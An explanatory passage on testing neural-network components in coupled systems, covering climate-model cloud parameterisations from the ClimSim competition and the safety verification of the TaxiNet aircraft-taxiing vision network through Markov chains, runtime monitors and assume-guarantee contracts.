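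The three-climate version used almost the same amount of training data, but a third of it came from a climate with seas 4 °C colder and a third from one with seas 4 °C warmer. This change had no detectable effect on the ordinary standalone score, but it raised survival to 70.0% and reduced coupled error. The extra climates probably covered some of the unusual states that a network's own errors produce.

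Lin and colleagues tried a harder standalone test that included states from the colder and warmer climates. Its scores predicted coupled error less well than the easier test's scores did, except for the networks trained on those climates.

Removing ozone from the inputs didn't detectably change the standalone error. It raised survival by 13.3 percentage points, but it also raised the median coupled error by 0.21 K. The researchers suspect that redundant inputs let a network learn correlations that hold only in the training data.

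### How many networks a fair comparison needs

Networks of the same version varied so much that researchers who trained only a few could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Of all 2,970 networks, the one with the smallest temperature biases by latitude and height used specific humidity as an input, although networks of that version crashed far more often than those of the standard version. A team that had trained only this network might have recommended the wrong input.

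Lin and colleagues estimated how many networks of each version a team would need for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference in coupled error. They estimated 29 for removing dropout, 312 for training on several climates and 384 for removing ozone. These estimates depend on how often runs crash and how widely their errors vary, so a more stable design would need fewer networks.

Even a one-year run may be too short. Most crashes happened in the first month, but errors in many of the surviving runs were still growing at the end of the year.

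### The ClimSim competition

In 2024, about 700 teams competed for $50,000 on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests. They predicted the output of embedded cloud simulations from ClimSim, a public dataset based on a model with realistic continents. The contest scored only standalone predictions, and hundreds of teams beat the strongest baseline, a U-Net neural network.

Hu, Subramaniam and colleagues had already run this U-Net stably inside the climate model (*Stable Machine-Learning Parameterization of Subgrid Processes in a Comprehensive Atmospheric Model*, 2024). They added a rule that uses temperature to divide cloud water into liquid and ice. *ClimSim-Online* (2023) packages the climate model so that outside researchers can run coupled tests too.

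*Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) then tested whether the contest's ranking held in coupled runs. The researchers took one design from each of the five winning teams, plus the U-Net, and trained each of the six designs in five ways. They repeated each training three times with different random starting values, which gave 90 networks. The table shows two of the five ways. The expanded inputs included memory, latitude and the large-scale changes that the simulator had just calculated.

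| Design | Contest place | Standalone accuracy in the new test | Coupled, standard inputs | Coupled, expanded inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezeformer | 1st | Highest | Stable | Crashed within ten days |
| Pure ResLSTM | 2nd | Middle | Stable | Temperature error varied more between runs |
| Pao Model | 3rd | Lowest | Stable | One of three runs finished |
| ConvNeXt | 4th | Middle | Large temperature drift | Lowest temperature error |
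| Encoder-Decoder LSTM | 5th | Middle | Stable | Temperature error varied more between runs |
| U-Net | Baseline | Middle | Stable | Stable |

Expanding the inputs improved the standalone accuracy of all six designs, but in coupled runs it made the contest-winning Squeezeformer crash and turned ConvNeXt from the least stable design into the most accurate for temperature. An engineer who relied on standalone scores would have chosen the Squeezeformer with expanded inputs, which had the worst coupled result.

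The researchers suspect that the Squeezeformer and the Pao Model learned unphysical links between distant layers of the atmosphere. Both use attention, which lets every layer affect the prediction for every other layer.

Lin, Hu and colleagues tested single networks with the same training settings for every design, whereas many of the winning entries averaged several different networks. Under these conditions, most of the winners' standalone lead over the U-Net disappeared. Small differences between designs are also unreliable because the test used only three networks per combination.

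Most combinations were nevertheless stable for years, a clear improvement on the ocean-planet experiment. With standard inputs, five of the six designs ran for five years without drifting even though they had no memory, so memory may matter less in this climate model or with these network designs. All 90 networks used the rule for dividing cloud water, so the results don't show how the designs would behave without it. The grid was also very coarse, with only 384 columns for the whole planet.

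A one-year test would have missed some of the failures. In two of the other training methods, one Pao Model network crashed in the middle of the fourth simulated year, after roughly 90,000 steps of 20 minutes each, and one ResLSTM network crashed in the middle of the fifth.

The ordinary software that connected the networks to the climate model also had a memory leak, which ended 10 of the 18 runs with expanded inputs during the fifth year. The researchers therefore judged all 18 on four years.

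### Errors that all the designs share

The best of the 90 runs had a temperature error 11.1% lower than the earlier U-Net study and a liquid-cloud error 20.2% lower, but no run was better on every measure. Only one run beat the earlier result for moisture, and it also used a U-Net.

The remaining errors were much the same across designs. Nearly all the coupled runs were too warm at high altitude over the poles, and all the designs left too little water vapour in the tropics. With standard inputs, they also produced too little extreme rain, which the expanded inputs partly corrected. The networks already shared an error in the standalone tests, where they added too much moisture near the surface in the tropics and too little higher up. Averaging several designs would not remove such a bias, because their errors are in the same direction.

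The recurrence shows why a shared bias matters more than its size suggests. With a at 0.98, a constant error of +0.01 per step builds up to 0.5. If the error is instead randomly +0.01 or −0.01, most of it cancels, and the typical total is

0.01 / √(1 − 0.98²) ≈ 0.05.

The root-mean-square score is 0.01 in both cases, although the constant error does ten times as much damage. Lin, Hu and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for average bias to the training objective, but they did not test it. The penalty would target a kind of error that the contest score did not distinguish from others.

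### Training a network on its own mistakes

Another remedy is to include the network's errors in its training. *Stable Simulation of the Community Atmosphere Model Using Machine-Learning Physical Parameterization* (2025) does this with experience replay. Training covers several consecutive steps, and the network's output from one step becomes part of its input for the next. The researchers store predictions with their most recent errors in a buffer and reuse them in later training. Fine-tuning a translator on a speech recogniser's real transcripts follows the same principle, although the climate network produces its own imperfect input.

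In the recurrence, ordinary training supplies only states where the earlier error is zero. Experience replay adds states with nonzero error, so training can also correct responses that would make an existing error larger.

The researchers completed three six-year coupled runs. Rainfall, surface temperature and the average state of the atmosphere were more accurate overall than in the conventional version of the model, and the network needed no extra physical constraints or tuning. Three runs are too few to estimate how often the method fails, since some of the competition designs crashed in only one of three runs.

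Joint training goes further by including the simulator in the training process. NeuralGCM (2024) has a differentiable simulator, so training can adjust the network using errors in the simulated weather several steps later. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Global climate modeling with improved precipitation characteristics by learning physics (GRIST-MPS v1.0)* that it is hard to tell whether such a network has learned how clouds behave or has partly learned to compensate for the simulator's faults. If it has learned to compensate, a later improvement to the simulator could make the whole model worse, as with the cancelling errors in the warehouse example.

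### A second network that switches storms on

Deep convection, the rising air that produces thunderstorms, is absent from most atmospheric columns at any moment. In *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering*, Germain, Balogh and colleagues (2025) wanted to imitate a conventional scheme in which deep convection was inactive in about 90% of columns. An earlier neural network produced small amounts of convection in columns that should have had none, which caused large errors near the poles and high in the atmosphere.

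Germain and colleagues added a second network as a trigger, which estimates the probability that convection is active in a column. If the probability is above 0.5, the first network calculates the heating and moistening. Otherwise, both are set to zero. The trigger is in effect a router that chooses between running one model and doing nothing.

The standalone scores did not show which threshold was best. A threshold of zero, which leaves convection on everywhere, gave the lowest error for individual columns because it never missed a storm, but it made the average heating and moistening far too strong. The training data probably contributed, because the researchers had selected it so that half the columns contained convection, compared with a tenth in the full simulation. A threshold of 0.5 removed the false signal near the poles but gave worse averages by latitude than the earlier network.

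The researchers therefore ran coupled tests. In five-year runs, the version with the trigger was stable and outperformed the earlier network. However, it was trained to reproduce an existing hand-tuned scheme, so the experiment shows that a network can replace that scheme without crashing the model, but not that the network represents real storms better.

### Learning from 80 days of detailed weather

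The GRIST project takes its training data from a global simulation with cells 5 km wide, instead of from separate cloud simulations inside each column. Wang and colleagues used 80 days of this simulation, in four 20-day periods from different seasons, to train a network for a climate model with cells 120 km wide. The coupled model ran stably for more than six years. When checked against satellite measurements of rainfall, it reduced two common faults of the conventional version: overly strong bands of rain and too much light rain in the tropics.

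The conventional scheme still supplied the heating and moistening in several layers near the surface. The researchers left out the vertical speed of the air, which should in theory be a useful input, because including it made the model unstable over mountains and other complex terrain.

In one study, three network designs with the same data, inputs and connection to the simulator all ran stably but settled into different long-term climates. The design with the best standalone accuracy also gave the best coupled simulation, but this is not a general rule, because it did not hold in the competition tests. Training networks to minimize absolute error does not always help either. The GRIST team chose it because it gave lower biases on its validation data, but it had raised coupled error on the ocean planet.

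### Tests in a warmer climate

Climate models have to predict conditions that no one has recorded. According to Han and colleagues, a 2018 network trained on the present climate of an ocean planet did well when the sea was 2 °C warmer but made large errors at 4 °C. Joint training did not solve this problem for NeuralGCM. Its results were also reasonable with 1 or 2 °C of warming, but at 4 °C its average surface temperature drifted back towards the present-day value.

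Han and colleagues trained a network on one year of present-day data from a model with realistic continents. The coupled model then ran for ten years in the present climate and ten years with the sea 4 °C warmer, without drifting in either. They compared the warm run with a run of a conventional model and with one that used embedded cloud simulations, the method the network imitates.

| Measure in the warm climate | Network | Conventional model |
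|---|---|---|
| Typical error in average rainfall (mm per day) | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Average surface temperature error over land and ice (K) | +0.54 | −0.92 |
| Largest surface temperature errors (K) | about 5 | about 3 |

The network's clearest advantage was in heavy rain. In the present climate, rain on the wettest 5% of days averaged 19.7 mm per day with the network and 19.5 with the embedded cloud simulations, but only 15.4 in the conventional model. The network also reproduced much of the increase in heavy rain under warming.

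Memory was essential here, since a version without it crashed on day 28 in the present climate and on day 10 in the warm one. A version without information about sunlight, heat radiation from the surface, and land was stable for ten years but made the atmosphere much too dry, which shows that long-term stability does not guarantee a realistic climate.

The full version still made the atmosphere somewhat too dry in both climates, produced far too much liquid cloud at middle and high latitudes, and got relative humidity high in the atmosphere wrong by as much as 50%. It also still used conventional formulas for some cloud properties, such as the fraction of each column that clouds cover.

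Han and colleagues conclude that the network learned the underlying physics and not just statistical patterns in the training data. The ten-year run makes this more plausible, but it tested only one uniform warming of the sea in one climate model. They describe only one trained network for each version, and the ocean-planet experiment showed how much networks of the same version can differ.

Germain and colleagues had to replace one of their network's inputs, total water content, with relative humidity to get good results in a warmer climate. When they instead trained the network on data from a warmer climate, it did about equally well in warm and present-day simulations.

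Most of these coupled tests, including the decade-long warm run, used sea surface temperatures that the researchers set in advance. This limits how far an error can grow, because the sea keeps pulling the air above it back towards a fixed temperature. In a full climate projection, the sea also warms or cools as clouds change how much sunlight reaches it. A network that makes clouds slightly too bright could gradually cool the ocean, and this error can't appear in a run with fixed sea temperatures.

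## A taxiing aircraft: deriving system safety from a vision network's measured errors

Engineers need to know how often a vision network would steer an aircraft off a taxiway before they try it on a real aircraft. One approach is to measure the network's error rates on test images, put them into a simple model of the aircraft and its controller, and calculate how often the whole system would fail.

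*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives system safety from the measured errors of TaxiNet, a vision network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a picture from a camera on the aircraft to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to the line. A controller steers by these estimates, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes another picture. The system fails if the aircraft gets more than 8 metres from the centre line, which takes it off the taxiway, or turns more than 35 degrees away from the line.

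### From test images to a Markov chain

The analysis has five steps:

1. Divide the possible positions into five classes (far left, left, centre, right and far right) and the headings into three (left, straight and right).
2. Run TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and headings, and count how often it mistakes each class for another. The table of counts is called a confusion matrix.
3. Turn the counts into probabilities. For example, TaxiNet read 2,139 of the 7,035 straight headings as left, which gives a probability of 30.4%.
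4. Combine these probabilities with fixed rules for the controller and the aircraft's movement. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state.
5. Use a program called PRISM to calculate the probability of reaching a failure within a given number of steps.

The chain contains no images and none of the network's parameters, so it stays small however large the network is. In the chain, as in a coupled climate run, each error affects the situations the network handles next.

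The measured probabilities for heading were:

| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

An aircraft that starts on the centre line and heads straight needs at least three steps to leave the taxiway. The published probabilities show how this is most likely to happen:

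- The controller steers right with probability 0.266, usually because TaxiNet read the straight heading as left. The aircraft is now right of centre and heading right.
- It should steer left, but with probability 0.199 it goes straight, which takes the aircraft to the far right.
- With probability 0.172 it goes straight again, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

The product of the three probabilities is 0.91%. The same sequence on the left has a probability of about 0.006%, because TaxiNet classifies left headings correctly far more often than right ones. An engineer who knew only TaxiNet's overall heading accuracy, 70%, could not tell that nearly all of this risk is on the right.

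These percentages describe the simplified model, not Boeing's aircraft. TaxiNet's estimates are off by an average of 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees. A real controller could respond with small corrections, whereas one wrong turn in the model moves the aircraft sideways by a whole position class.

### A check that rejects doubtful images

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a runtime check that monitors the network's internal activity for signs of error as it processes an image. Using a separate set of 5,554 images, they searched for patterns of activity that occurred only when TaxiNet's estimate was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One pattern occurred in 755 images, all with errors that large.

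If a new image produces one of the selected patterns, the system discards it and takes another. After ten rejections in a row, it stops. The last three rows of this table follow from the published transition probabilities.

| Measure | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Images accepted | 100% | 82.1% |
| Position class correct | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Heading class correct | 70.0% | 76.0% |
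| Aircraft leaves the taxiway within 3 steps | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Aircraft turns too far within 3 steps | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Aircraft leaves the taxiway within 29 steps | about 21% | about 14% |

The check improved the network's accuracy by only a few percentage points, but it more than halved the risk of leaving the taxiway over three steps. Over 29 steps, it reduced that risk by about a third.

The model assumes that each new image has the same 17.9% chance of rejection, whatever happened to the previous one. The probability of ten rejections in a row is then 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. In fog, however, the next image would probably be rejected for the same reason as the last, so the system might stop much more often than the model predicts.

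### Safe if the errors stay within a bound

The Markov chain gives a probability of failure. An assume-guarantee argument aims for a firmer conclusion, that the system is always safe provided one component keeps to a stated condition. For the taxiing aircraft, it has two premises:

- The controller and the aircraft stay safe whenever the network's estimates satisfy condition A.
- The camera and the network always satisfy condition A.

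If both are true, the whole system is safe. Such a condition on a component is often called a contract. Uber's path predictor needed labels that stayed fairly steady, and a contract would have made that requirement explicit.

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) describe how to derive condition A automatically. They first confirmed that the controller keeps the aircraft safe when every estimate is correct. They then allowed the estimates to take any value, traced every failure back to the estimates that made it unavoidable, and ruled those out. The result is the weakest condition sufficient for safety, so it rules out no more than necessary.

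Suppose the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres right of the centre line and heading right by more than about 12 degrees. In a version of the model with three position classes, the network may output any of three estimates: right of centre and heading right, right of centre and heading straight, or in the centre and heading right. Only the first is correct, but all three make the controller steer left. An ordinary accuracy test would count the other two as errors, although neither would endanger the aircraft.

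This condition gives the network the kind of specification that Kästner and colleagues say learned components lack. It defines only which readings are safe for this controller, not what a correct reading of a photograph is. Changing the controller could therefore invalidate the condition even if the network stayed the same.

### Who has to show that the bound holds

The team that builds the controller can prove the first premise with standard software, because the controller's rules are written down and the team has a model of the aircraft. Whoever supplies the camera and the network is responsible for the second premise. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove this premise formally, because the network is too large and nobody can describe mathematically every image the camera might take.

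*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) similarly reports that Reluplex, an early program for proving properties of neural networks, worked on small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with network size. Certification objectives still call for evidence that a network behaves stably across all its intended operating conditions, including rare ones.

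Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest using condition A as a monitor instead, which stops the system when the sequence of estimates during taxiing breaks the condition. They confirmed with PRISM that the modelled aircraft then never leaves the taxiway or turns too far. However, the monitor also causes unnecessary stops. As the taxi run got longer, the probability that the monitor would intervene approached 1, though more slowly with a more accurate network.

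The monitor can calculate the aircraft's true position from the sequence of commands alone, because in the model the starting point is known and every command moves the aircraft exactly as predicted. Wind or a slippery surface could move a real aircraft away from the calculated position, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the movement model. It also assumes that stopping is safe, which may not be true on a busy taxiway.

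### When the light changes

Both 2023 analyses used error rates from one collection of images, and the Markov-chain study explicitly assumes that the images seen in operation come from the same distribution. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided TaxiNet's test images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 70% of the images overall, but in 91.25% of the bright ones and 53.87% of the dark ones.

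They built a separate Markov chain for each lighting condition and calculated the risk that the aircraft would stray too far from the centre line within 40 steps. The aircraft had at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and heading straight.

| Lighting | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 36.8% |
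| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

An engineer who had only the pooled figure would overestimate the risk in bright light tenfold and greatly underestimate it in the dark. Starting in good light is slightly safer than ending in it, probably because the aircraft has time to settle on the line before the dark stretch.

The order of light and dark is often unknown in advance, so Watson and colleagues also derived a bound that holds for any order. Engineers look for a range of conditions at the start of a segment such that, in either kind of light, the chance of failure is at most ε and an aircraft that doesn't fail ends the segment within the same range. The chance of failure over k segments is then at most

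1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

With ε at 1% and 20 segments, the bound is 18%. The true risk may be much lower, because the calculation uses the worst case for every segment. The bound covers only the conditions the engineers included. Fog, snow or a wet surface that reflects the lights would each need its own images and chain.

### Errors that repeat

The chains for TaxiNet also assume that, for a given position and heading, the network's error at each step is independent of its earlier errors. Consecutive video frames are usually too similar for that. In the taxiing test in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), the controller acts every 0.05 seconds, or 320 times in 16 seconds, so a shadow that misleads the network in one frame will probably still be there in the next.

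Suppose the network is wrong in 5% of frames. If the errors are independent, the probability that three given frames in a row are all wrong is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125.

If each error instead repeats in the next frame with probability 0.8, it is

0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.032,

which is 256 times as high. The network is still wrong in 5% of frames overall, provided that an error follows a correct frame only about 1% of the time. Errors now come in runs that last five frames on average. A test on separate, shuffled images would give the same 5% in both cases, so engineers need to test on continuous recordings and measure how long the errors last.

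A persistent error can be much more dangerous than the taxiing model predicts. Suppose a misaligned camera makes TaxiNet read every heading one class too far to the left and every position as central. If the aircraft starts on the centre line, the controller steers right, then goes straight twice, and the aircraft always leaves the taxiway on the third step. The chain with independent errors gave the same route a probability of 0.91%.

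Repeated errors don't always raise the average risk so much. The pooled chain of Watson and colleagues redraws the lighting at every step. The two heading accuracies imply that about 43% of the images were bright. If 43% of taxi runs were bright throughout and the rest dark throughout, the average risk would be about 33%, close to the pooled chain's 30.7%. But the failures would be concentrated in the dark runs, so an airline that taxied mostly at night would have far more of them.

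### What a test without failures can show

A test with no failures still leaves room for a small failure rate. If the true rate is p, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that 95% confidence allows:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 0.3%. To show that it is below one in a million, engineers would need about three million trials without a failure.

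The same limit applies to each entry in a confusion matrix. TaxiNet never mistook a far-left position for one on the right, but the test set had only 398 images from the far left. The true probability of this error could therefore be as high as 0.75%, while the Markov chain uses exactly zero. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the risk of failure, but on their harder problems the program could not go beyond the three-step case within two hours. They reached three steps only by leaving out the errors that never occurred in the test.

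The formula also requires independent trials. If errors repeat with probability 0.8, as in the example above, 1,000 consecutive frames provide about as much information about the error rate as 118 independent ones. An hour of video from one sunny morning can contain many thousands of frames but provide almost no information about the error rate in rain.

Five components with three versions each can form 3⁵, or 243, different systems. Showing that each system has a failure rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 failure-free trials per system, or 729,000 in all. Adding a fourth version of one component would create another 81 systems. Engineers can't safely apply the results for one system to another, because even a better component can make a system worse, as the depth estimator did.

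### Guarantees for a new environment

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, try to measure how far a safety guarantee still applies when conditions change. They replace each measured error rate with an interval. TaxiNet's 30.4% rate of reading straight as left, for example, would become a range of roughly 29% to 32%. The 25% rate of correct answers for the far left would become a wider range, roughly 21% to 30%, because there are fewer images. The software then calculates the lowest probability of success for any combination of values within the intervals.

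Before using the system somewhere new, engineers collect data there and calculate the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. The final guarantee therefore combines a minimum probability of success with a degree of confidence that this minimum applies in the new place.

Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that steers towards a target. In four test sets from the original environment, the confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments where the position estimates had a large constant bias, the confidence was 0.00, and the agent's success rate fell from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%. The method detected every case in which the old guarantee no longer held.

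These were easy cases, because the researchers left out smaller shifts they could not clearly classify. They also summarised the confidence by its median over all the system's states, so a change that affected only a few states, such as positions at the far right of a taxiway, could leave the median almost unchanged. The guarantee was also loose, with a lower bound of 58% on the success rate when the agent succeeded in every run.

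*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) instead corrects the network's output during use. The method learns from data which true situations could produce each output in different weather, and the controller acts on the most dangerous of them. For instance, if the network estimates in fog that the car ahead is 30 metres away, and it has previously given that estimate in fog at true distances from 20 to 35 metres, the controller responds as if the car were 20 metres away.

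Miao and colleagues tested the method on simulated cars that keep their lane and their distance from the car in front. In 45 scenarios where the uncorrected system had become unsafe, the correction kept 33 safe and lengthened the journey by an average of only 2.8%. They attribute the 12 remaining failures to situations outside the range they had learned from the data. In an assume-guarantee argument, this is a failure of the second premise, which they could check only on examples.
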